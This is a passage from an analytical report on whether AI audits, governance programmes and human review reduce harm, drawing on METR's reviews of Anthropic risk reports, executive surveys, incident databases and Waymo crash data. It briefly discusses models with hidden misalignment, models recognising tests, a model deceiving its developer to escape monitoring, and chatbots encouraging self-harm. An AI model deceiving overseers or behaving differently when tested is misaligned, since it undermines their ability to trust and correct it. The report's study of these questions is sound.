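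Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that companies have made claims precise enough to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that outside investigators should first produce more evidence about whether people could lose control of AI, and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge both the risk and the investigators' competence. Readers could learn from an assurance level how much access an auditor had, but they would still have to trust the auditor's interpretation of the evidence.

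### When the conclusion is right but the support is weak

In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that covers the danger of its models acting against the company's wishes. Anthropic had concluded that the overall risk was low. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

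Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring seem weaker to them than the published evidence suggested.

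An executive who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic could be badly misled about the next model. The table uses invented figures for a company and a reviewer who agree about the current model. Each multiplies together the chance that the model is misaligned, the chance that it could then cause a catastrophe, and the chance that the safeguards would fail.

| Assessment | Misaligned | Capable of catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Total risk |
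|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer, current model | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Company, next model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Reviewer, next model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Once both accept that the next model is much more capable, the reviewer's estimate is 100 times the company's. They had agreed earlier almost entirely because of a limitation that AI developers are working to remove. A company that treated the agreement as approval of its safeguards would therefore be most overconfident when it needed those safeguards most.

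The October review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages but did neither. A reviewer working only from a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but can't easily discover a problem the company failed to mention.

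In an earlier review, in March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might recognise tests, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was also more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was sensible to use in March, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

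A safety claim can be poorly supported even when reviewers see confidential material. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had shared confidential material, but its conclusion still rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR judged this support inadequate in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

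Better access did lead to more definite findings elsewhere. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that deeper access and a broader analysis let it state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Anthropic shared extensive confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

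The auditor's greater access didn't give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when competition adds to the risk. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers therefore get a better-informed opinion but have little chance to check it, which is the situation Cotra wants to avoid.

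### When human review helps

Organisations often rely on a person to catch what tests and audits miss. The EU AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu observe that it doesn't define how well they must do so or how anyone should check.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the best-known case against human oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some forbid decisions made entirely by software, others let officials override it, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that they mostly can't. They often accept bad advice and reject good advice,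 and their own biases can influence which recommendations they override.

Green's second point is that an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had trouble defending if it can answer every criticism by saying that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official may also take the blame for a choice that senior managers and the software's supplier made. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision fits Green's argument. The court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because each judge remained free to disagree with the score.

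Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review this case before the agency adopts the system. He doesn't recommend removing the human reviewer and trusting the software.

People sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

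*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. For example, an AI system might decide 950 of 1,000 cases correctly. A reviewer who corrects 30 of its 50 mistakes but overturns 60 correct decisions leaves 920 right. The review may look valuable because of the 30 corrections, unless someone also counts the 60 new mistakes.

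This result is worrying for human review of increasingly capable AI, but the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, not whether reviewers notice rare dangers. A reviewer who makes many small decisions slightly worse might still be worthwhile if they prevent one disaster. There is little reason for optimism about that, though, because the testers let through most of the dangerous commands from a programming agent.

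*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an effective reviewer needs: enough power to change what the system does, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. An employee who approves hundreds of actions a day, and whose bonus depends on speed, may lack most of these. Organisations can also test their reviewers. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray screening to measure whether staff notice them, and the retailer could plant a few bad refunds among those its employees review. It could then consider their detection rate before giving the agent more access.

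### Did any of these checks change deployment?

Supporters of AI audits expect them to increase the use of AI. Brundage and colleagues write that the lack of rigorous outside scrutiny holds back confident deployment in high-stakes work, and they list more confident investment and deployment among the benefits of auditing. More deployment could be good if the audits are sound and steer customers towards safer systems. It is also how risk compensation would begin. Brundage and colleagues predict this increase but don't measure how much deployment followed an audit.

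METR published its March review weeks after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so the review can't have persuaded Anthropic to release that model. The October and November reviews also concerned models that existed in July. The reviews could still have influenced later releases, or how much freedom Anthropic gave its models internally.

For Local Law 144, researchers counted the audits that employers published. To tell whether the law changed the use of automated hiring tools, they would also need to know how many employers used them before and after it took effect, and how many applicants the tools screened in each period. Some employers may have bought a tool because it had a clean audit, while others may have dropped one to avoid the trouble of auditing it. It is also hard to tell whether a certificate leads a company to expand, because companies that already plan to expand have a reason to seek one.

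Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms is the most direct argument that a safeguard increases exposure. His evidence comes from the wording of policies and from research on human judgement. Testing the claim would require finding agencies that rejected an algorithm, or were about to, and then accepted it once the plan included a human reviewer.

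## What companies that use AI report about governance, deployment and incidents

Surveys of executives come closest to recording how governance affects companies' decisions to deploy AI. A few include questions about what a company does when it wants to deploy AI before its governance is ready, and some compare companies with stronger and weaker controls. The answers depend on what executives know and are willing to admit. Most of the sponsors sell AI or advice on governing it, but there is little other evidence about ordinary companies.

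### Nearly every large company has formal governance

In September 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 senior executives for IBM (2026). They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% said it had a board committee just for AI. Responsibility for AI agents' mistakes was much less settled, and only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

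In the same month, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a smaller American survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) found that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

If 98% of 202 companies have a policy, only about four don't, which is far too few to show whether having a policy changes deployment or prevents incidents. A useful comparison has to compare companies with strong governance to companies with weak governance, and the surveys mostly rely on executives to say which kind their company has.

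Many executives rate their own governance poorly. In the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey of 500 legal and executive leaders, published in May 2026 as *The AI Governance Gap*, 87% had formal principles or policies, but only 22% said these worked effectively in practice. The consulting firm BCG found that the share of organisations with a responsible AI programme rose from 52% in 2022 to 85% in 2025, while the share with a fully mature one rose only from 16% to 25%. BCG concluded that many are "chasing the label, not the substance". *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control.

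Widespread symbolic compliance would produce answers like these, but widespread false assurance among the respondents would not, because executives who say their controls don't work are presumably not relying on them. Their colleagues may be less sceptical. A sales manager, for example, may know that the review board approved an agent but not that the person who runs the board has doubts. Executives can also be wrong about which controls they need. When EY (2025) asked 975 senior executives to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. A sponsor that sells governance services also benefits from reporting that governance is poor.

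### What companies do when governance is not ready

IBM asked organisations what they do when they want to deploy AI faster than their governance and compliance frameworks can handle. A third (33%) delay deployment until governance is ready, while 56% continue within agreed risk limits as governance adapts. The companies that wait are holding back, so they could deploy much more once their governance is in place. Any that go ahead regardless have little caution for governance to reduce.

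The 56% are harder to classify, because an agreed limit is a kind of restraint. The limit might keep a retailer's AI agent to refunds under $20, or be so high that no manager has ever reached it. IBM's published results don't distinguish strict limits from loose ones, although the difference could determine whether better governance reduces the number of incidents.

Suppose 100 companies each want their agents to perform a million actions a year. As in IBM's survey, 33 are waiting and 56 are working within limits. Suppose also that the other 11 already use agents fully. Better governance then cuts the incident rate from 10 to 5 per million actions, and the remaining companies move to full use.

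| Effect of the agreed limits | Incidents before | Incidents expected if use stayed the same | Incidents at full use | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 335 | 500 | 49% |
| They halve use | 390 | 195 | 500 | 156% |

In this example, governance backfires if the limits had been reducing use by more than about 30%. Real companies would probably not all move to full use, so the table exaggerates the response.

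If executives delayed deployment because they feared harm, finishing the governance work removes that fear, and the extra deployment is risk compensation. But if they waited only because company policy required a review, they would have deployed earlier without the policy, so governance only delayed the exposure.

Such delays seem to be common. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells compliance software, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. That 96% would include a respondent who had only one affected initiative in a hundred. In a survey of 1,667 senior executives by IBM and Oxford Economics between April and June 2026, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey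 Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*.

*AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of decision-makers in EY's September survey knew their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster. This suggests that governance does slow deployment, since people would otherwise have no need to bypass it, but that companies may skip it when they face a deadline. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, because a company that skipped one review in five years counts the same as one that skips them every week. Bypassing can also give the board false assurance if it believes that every system in use has passed a review.

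The same survey offers some evidence that reviews affect what companies do. Of the companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Companies may have cancelled a launch, made it smaller, or fixed the problem and launched as planned. At the retailer, a review might find that the agent can refund the same order twice. Fixing this would make each refund safer, but managers may then feel ready to let the agent handle more of them.

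EY's surveys differ on how much companies value speed. Between 30 January and 17 February 2026, a polling firm questioned 500 leaders of American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees for EY (2026). 85% said their organisation prioritised speed to market and iterative innovation, while managing regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves. The other 15% chose "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". This second option is so extreme that leaders of a company with a serious but limited testing programme would probably choose the first, so the result is weak evidence that 85% show no restraint.

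Executives in the March poll also estimated that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight, and 45% of them said employees' use of unauthorised AI tools had led to a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year. Formal governance is unlikely to have encouraged deployments that nobody submitted for approval. In half of the companies, the head of AI governance could independently halt an important project that failed safety or ethical standards. In another 42%, this required the board or chief executive. The poll had no question about how often anyone had used this power.

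In December, EY (2026) reported that senior American leaders were willing to accept slower rollouts and higher costs to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. This doesn't establish that companies became more careful during the year, because the March poll covered only the technology industry and asked about priorities. It is also easier to endorse a slower rollout in a survey than to delay a launch.

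### Companies with stronger controls give agents more freedom

The closest survey evidence on risk compensation comes from a larger study by EY and Oxford Economics, described in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. The study covered 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Only 6% of them, about 105, said their organisation could monitor most or all of its agents, detect problems and recover from them, a combination EY calls an "agentic chain of control".

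| | With connected controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval | 54% | 33% |
| Willing to let agents handle regulatory filings without prior human approval | 46% | 24% |
| Stopped every incorrect agent action before it took effect | 77% | 62% |

The last row includes only organisations that had seen an incorrect action. Taken at face value, the table shows better protection together with more willingness to take risks, as risk compensation theory predicts. The 21-percentage-point gap on financial transactions is too large to attribute to the small number of organisations with these controls, provided they are typical of such organisations.

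But, as with certification, a company that already plans to expand what its agents do has good reason to build controls first, and removing them might lead it to run the same agents with less protection. A one-time survey can't distinguish such a company from one that installed controls for another reason and then became bolder. In the AAA-ICDR Institute's figures, 63% of organisations with extensive AI deployment had a clear process for escalating incidents, compared with 3% of those with limited deployment. Here too, companies may deploy more because they have such a process, or may set one up because they have deployed more.

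Executives' willingness to use agents could also differ from their actual use, as programmers' wishes differed from their habits in Wu and colleagues' survey. Across the whole EY and Oxford Economics sample, agents could already start financial transactions at 21% of organisations, but the published comparison of leaders with and without connected controls covers only what they would allow, not what their agents did.

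Organisations with connected controls were more likely to have stopped every mistake, which is encouraging. At least one incorrect action took effect at 23% of them, compared with 38% of the others, a relative difference of about 40%. If the rate of incidents per action were 40% lower, agents would have to take about two thirds more actions to cancel the reduction. However, these figures count an organisation that stopped 99 of 100 mistakes as a failure and one that stopped its only mistake as a success. Calculating an offset would require the number of actions and the number of mistakes. In the survey, 99% of organisations had at least one problem or near miss with an agent during the year, and EY did not ask how serious these were.

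Some sellers of governance services openly promise that governance will increase deployment. Tom Puthiyamadam, who leads advisory services at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, argues that leaders who have invested in governance are moving faster "because they have the confidence to scale". He presents both the confidence and the faster deployment as benefits. Yet when Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 American business leaders in early 2026, 78% were less than fully confident that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days.

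Checks also become less common around deployment, when exposure begins. In the AAA-ICDR survey, 72% of organisations applied governance while developing and testing a system, but only 37% did so when deciding whether it was ready to deploy and 44% when monitoring it afterwards. External certification seems to have little influence so far. Only 13% of IBM's respondents required independent assurance or certification to manage the risks of other companies' AI.

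### Whether better governance means fewer failures

The best-known claim that governance reduces AI failures comes from a 2022 survey of more than 1,000 executives by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review. *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, a summary of the survey by Mills, Singer and colleagues, reports that companies that scaled up their responsible AI programme before scaling up their use of AI had nearly 30% fewer AI failures.

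This result comes partly from how the comparison is set up. A company that puts governance ahead of expansion will tend to have fewer AI systems, and Mills and colleagues point out that more numerous and complex applications bring more risk. If one company has 10 failures in 100 applications and a more cautious one has 7 in 70, the cautious company has 30% fewer failures but the same failure rate. It may still have spared people harm by moving slowly, but that benefit would come from having fewer applications in use, and it could disappear once the company decided its governance programme was ready and expanded.

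It is also unclear what the executives counted as a failure. Mills and colleagues write that nearly a quarter of participants reported AI failures, and that the true number is probably higher because companies without a programme may not know about theirs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, also produced with BCG, cites a global survey in which 70% of respondents acknowledged at least one failure. The surveys' wording or year may explain the gap. If the total can vary this much, a 30% difference between two groups could easily come from differences in what each group considers a failure.

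MIT Sloan Management Review also asked a panel of 20 AI experts whether mature programmes minimise failures, and 17 agreed. Most of them explained how a programme ought to work and did not cite measured results. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute said it depends, because responsible AI has no common definition. Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica agreed with the claim but warned that detecting a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, especially when the failure is good for business.

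EY made a similar claim three years later in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*. In its 2025 survey of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, those with defined principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks than those without. EY appears to have counted each category of harm a company had suffered, such as biased output or a breach of AI regulations, as one risk. If so, a company with one biased decision would score the same as a company with a thousand. More than half of the companies also reported damage to their sustainability goals, which can happen when AI works as intended.

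EY also found that companies that lost more than $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 of 10 correct controls, while those that lost $1 million or less had 6.4. This looks more like a relationship between protection and harm, but the comparison doesn't account for how much AI each company used. A bank that loses $10 million on 100 million automated decisions loses less per decision (10 cents) than a retailer that loses $1 million on 5 million (20 cents). Because 99% of the companies surveyed reported some financial loss, there were again almost none without losses to compare with.

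Incidents can also lead companies to adopt or change governance rules. In IBM's 2026 survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. A survey taken shortly afterwards would find many companies with both a recent incident and new rules, which would make governance look useless or harmful. Cautious executives may create the opposite bias by adopting more rules and also choosing safer uses of AI.

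In *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, Nordqvist (2026) explains that IBM's 80% is not an incident rate. It covers everything from a failed agent to a security breach, but only incidents that somebody reported upwards. Nordqvist also cautions against assuming that the other 60% did nothing, since they could have retrained staff or repaired the software without changing the policy.

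Incident totals for the whole economy also don't show whether responsible AI programmes make deployment safer or riskier. BCG notes that the public AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harms and near harms, recorded 51% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, while these programmes were spreading. If the use of AI grew by more than 51%, incidents per use fell. But the programmes could still have contributed to the rise if companies would have deployed AI more slowly without them.

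### What 480 public incidents can show

Executives' answers are hard to check, so *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) starts from known incidents. It uses 480 of 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, leaving out cases from before 2020 and those about deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams or copyright. The remaining cases run from 2020 to 2026. The study uses automated text analysis to look for signs that the organisations involved had followed nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and Europe's data protection law.

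Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The rest emerged through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents (21 of 24) as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's duty to monitor systems after release, compared with 5.3% of the others (about 24 of 456). They suggest that internal monitoring may directly improve compliance and recommend that organisations start with it.

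Much of this gap comes from the way they measured compliance. They judged whether an organisation had monitored its system by how the incident was discovered and by words in the reports that relate to monitoring, so an organisation whose monitoring had found the problem was very likely to pass. The gap was much smaller on the NIST framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%, which also covers steps such as withdrawing a faulty system. Even that comparison is partly circular, because monitoring also counts towards the NIST score.

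"Compliance" is also a misleading word for many of these cases. An organisation whose AI failed in 2021 could not have broken the EU AI Act, which dates from 2024 and whose obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027, according to IBM's survey release. Public reports are also a poor guide to internal practice. Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, but a news report about a chatbot's mistake would rarely mention one. They acknowledge that evidence may be missing because of gaps in reporting, and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways.

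In 57.5% of the study's cases, the organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system after the incident, typically once harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Public failures therefore reduced exposure fairly often, at least for the system involved.

The study cannot show whether monitoring prevents incidents, because it includes only organisations that had one. Suppose it had found 10 organisations with monitoring and 100 without. If the economy has 1,000 organisations of each kind, 1% of those with monitoring had an incident, compared with 10% of those without. But if only 100 organisations have monitoring and 10,000 don't, the same 110 cases mean that 10% of those with monitoring had an incident, compared with 1% of those without.

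## How to tell a lower incident rate from lower perceived risk

A company that wants to know whether its governance program works will usually start by counting incident reports. But nobody can report a mistake that nobody noticed, so the count depends on three things:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × probability of detection and reporting

Before the retailer sets up its review board, its complaints agent takes 1 million actions a year. One in 10,000 goes wrong, and employees notice and report 20% of these mistakes. The board halves the incident rate. Managers then double the agent's workload, and better logs help employees report 60% of the mistakes.

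| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 1 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per 10,000 actions | 1 | 0.5 |
| True incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected and reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per million actions | 20 | 30 |

Reports triple, even though the number of mistakes stays the same and each action is half as likely to go wrong. Reports per million actions also rise, so dividing by use doesn't solve the problem. An executive who trusted either figure might cancel a program that works.

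Reports can also fall while the danger stays the same. Suppose employees report 60 of every 100 mistakes, and the retailer then cuts the bonus of anyone responsible for a mistake. Employees may start fixing most bad refunds without reporting them, so that only 20 mistakes are reported. The board would see reported mistakes fall by two thirds and might give the agent access to more records, even though the agent is no safer than before.

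*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes how to bound a trend when some incidents go unreported, and the retailer can use a simple version of this method. If it knows only that employees report between 20% and 60% of mistakes in any year, 20 reports could mean 33 to 100 mistakes, and 60 reports could mean 100 to 300. If reports rose from 20 to 60, the true number of mistakes could have stayed the same or grown as much as ninefold.

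### What public incident counts can show

Public databases have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, make a record and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If 70% of cases passed each step, only about 12% would reach the database.

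The 51% rise in AI Incident Database entries in 2025, which BCG quotes, therefore shows that the database recorded more publicised failures, but not whether AI became more dangerous per use. The percentage is also uncertain, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, a rise of 55%. The difference is probably because the database keeps adding incidents to past years.

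By spring 2026, only 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and most of them sent in articles they had come across. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. An insult from a famous chatbot is much more likely to be recorded than a wrong refund from a retailer.

The mix of incidents matters too. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, and the shares involving fraud and deliberate harm have grown. Scammers who clone an actor's voice operate outside any company's review process, so a rise in such scams is weak evidence about whether corporate governance works.

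The OECD runs a larger database that collects news stories automatically. It groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days of each other, so one incident can produce several entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which chatbots had encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. Matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

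Statistical corrections can help. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes estimating how many recent incidents have yet to be reported and using Google search data to adjust for changes in public attention. But the search correction could remove part of a real increase in incidents, because serious incidents also lead people to search.

The largest gap is in data on exposure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to fill it with two indexes. Their incident index combines news reports, lawsuits and AI companies' enforcement figures, and their usage index combines users, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose to 3.8 times their starting level and usage to 19 times, so incidents relative to usage fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated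 by leaving out one or two data series.

This is reasonable evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but weaker evidence that AI became safer. The incident index includes banned accounts and removed content, so a company that gets better at stopping misuse raises the index. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures relative to daily messages fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Trout (who works for an AI insurance underwriter) and colleagues also think the worst incidents have become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026.

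An incident rate can fall while the number of incidents grows. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the rate fell from 60% to 33% while the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. The totals are probably too high, because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and OpenAI had measured responses in especially difficult conversations. Allowing for rough uncertainty, they gave a 59% chance that exposure rose while the rate fell and a 10% chance that both rose. The remaining cases were too close to classify.

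Even a company with complete logs has to decide what to count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether near misses should count as incidents, and whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. If one fault causes the retailer's agent to refund 500 customers twice, the board could record 500 incidents or one. Switching from counting customers to counting faults would look like a huge improvement. Sidhu and colleagues also note that updating categories to keep up with technology makes incident counts harder to compare across years. The retailer should therefore choose its definition before the program starts, and keep counting by that definition even if it later adopts a better one.

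### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws could make detection more consistent, but the current ones cover few incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only serious incidents involving high-risk systems, not near misses. Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Companies must report an infrastructure disruption within two days, a death within 10 and any other serious incident within 15.

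Mumtaz and colleagues applied Article 73 to a set of incidents and found no sign of formal reporting in 82.9% of them. These duties begin only in December 2027, so the finding isn't evidence of noncompliance. The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Reports under the two rules go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

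California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. The definition covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk, so a developer may have to report before anyone is hurt. The law does not require public disclosure of these reports. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident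 reports.

None of these laws would require the retailer to report a wrong refund. They will also make it harder to compare incidents over time, because reports should jump when a new reporting duty begins, even if incidents are falling. For now, companies keep the most complete records internally, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that this prevents outsiders from analysing them or using them to hold developers accountable.

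### Waymo's crash rate

Driverless taxis are a rare case in which outsiders can see both incidents and exposure. US regulators require operators to report crashes, including minor ones, and Waymo publishes its mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

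The US road-safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an outside comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, though some of its mileage data came from Waymo. Operators of driverless cars have to report bumps that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that 22% definitely or possibly qualified. On this basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human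 drivers* (2026). Comparing every bump Waymo reported with human drivers' police reports would probably have made Waymo look more dangerous.

The choice of outcome and benchmark also affects which city looks best. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Institute found crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. Both results could be correct, because the two analyses cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Neither result necessarily applies elsewhere. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars in Waymo's data travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

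A low crash rate doesn't prove that total crashes fell. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. If every mile replaced one that a person would have driven, Waymo prevented about 841 crashes. But cheap or convenient rides may create new trips. If less than about 18% of the miles replaced human driving, Waymo increased the total number of injury crashes. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of a governance program, because it compares Waymo with human drivers rather than with itself before such a program.

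### How much data rare incidents require

Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles over 67.1 million miles, and none in Atlanta over 8.6 million. These two clean records support very different conclusions. If the true rate is p, the chance of no incidents in n independent uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

If each use has probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n uses falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n uses without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For Waymo in Los Angeles, the bound is 0.04 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't rule out that Waymo is more dangerous than a human driver.

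The bound also depends on the uses being independent. If the retailer tries its agent on 10,000 nearly identical complaints and has no incidents, it may learn almost nothing about how the agent would handle an unusual complaint.

Comparing two periods takes more data. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real change four times out of five. With equal exposure in both periods and the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents they should expect at the old rate is roughly

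3.92 ÷ (1 − √r)²

where r is the new rate as a share of the old one.

| Fall in incident rate | Expected incidents before | Expected incidents after | Actions needed in each period at an old rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 219 | 164 | 2.2 million |
| 50% | 46 | 23 | 460,000 |
| 75% | 16 | 4 | 160,000 |

If employees report only a fifth of incidents, the retailer needs five times as many actions, or 2.3 million in each period, to detect a halved rate. At one incident per million actions, it would need 46 million even with perfect reporting. Very large effects take less data to detect. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found a statistically significant reduction in serious-injury crashes after 56.7 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about 12 such crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's current benchmark.

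Risk compensation is harder to detect than the safeguard's effect because it usually offsets only part of that effect. If the safeguard alone would leave 60 incidents a year and riskier use raises that to 70, detecting the difference would take about ten years of data from both a group that behaves as before and one that adapts. A company that waits for a statistically significant rise in harm may learn about it far too late, so it also needs earlier signs.

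### Near misses and planted failures

A near miss is a failure that someone catches before it does harm. Near misses are more common than harmful incidents, so a trend in them shows up sooner. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

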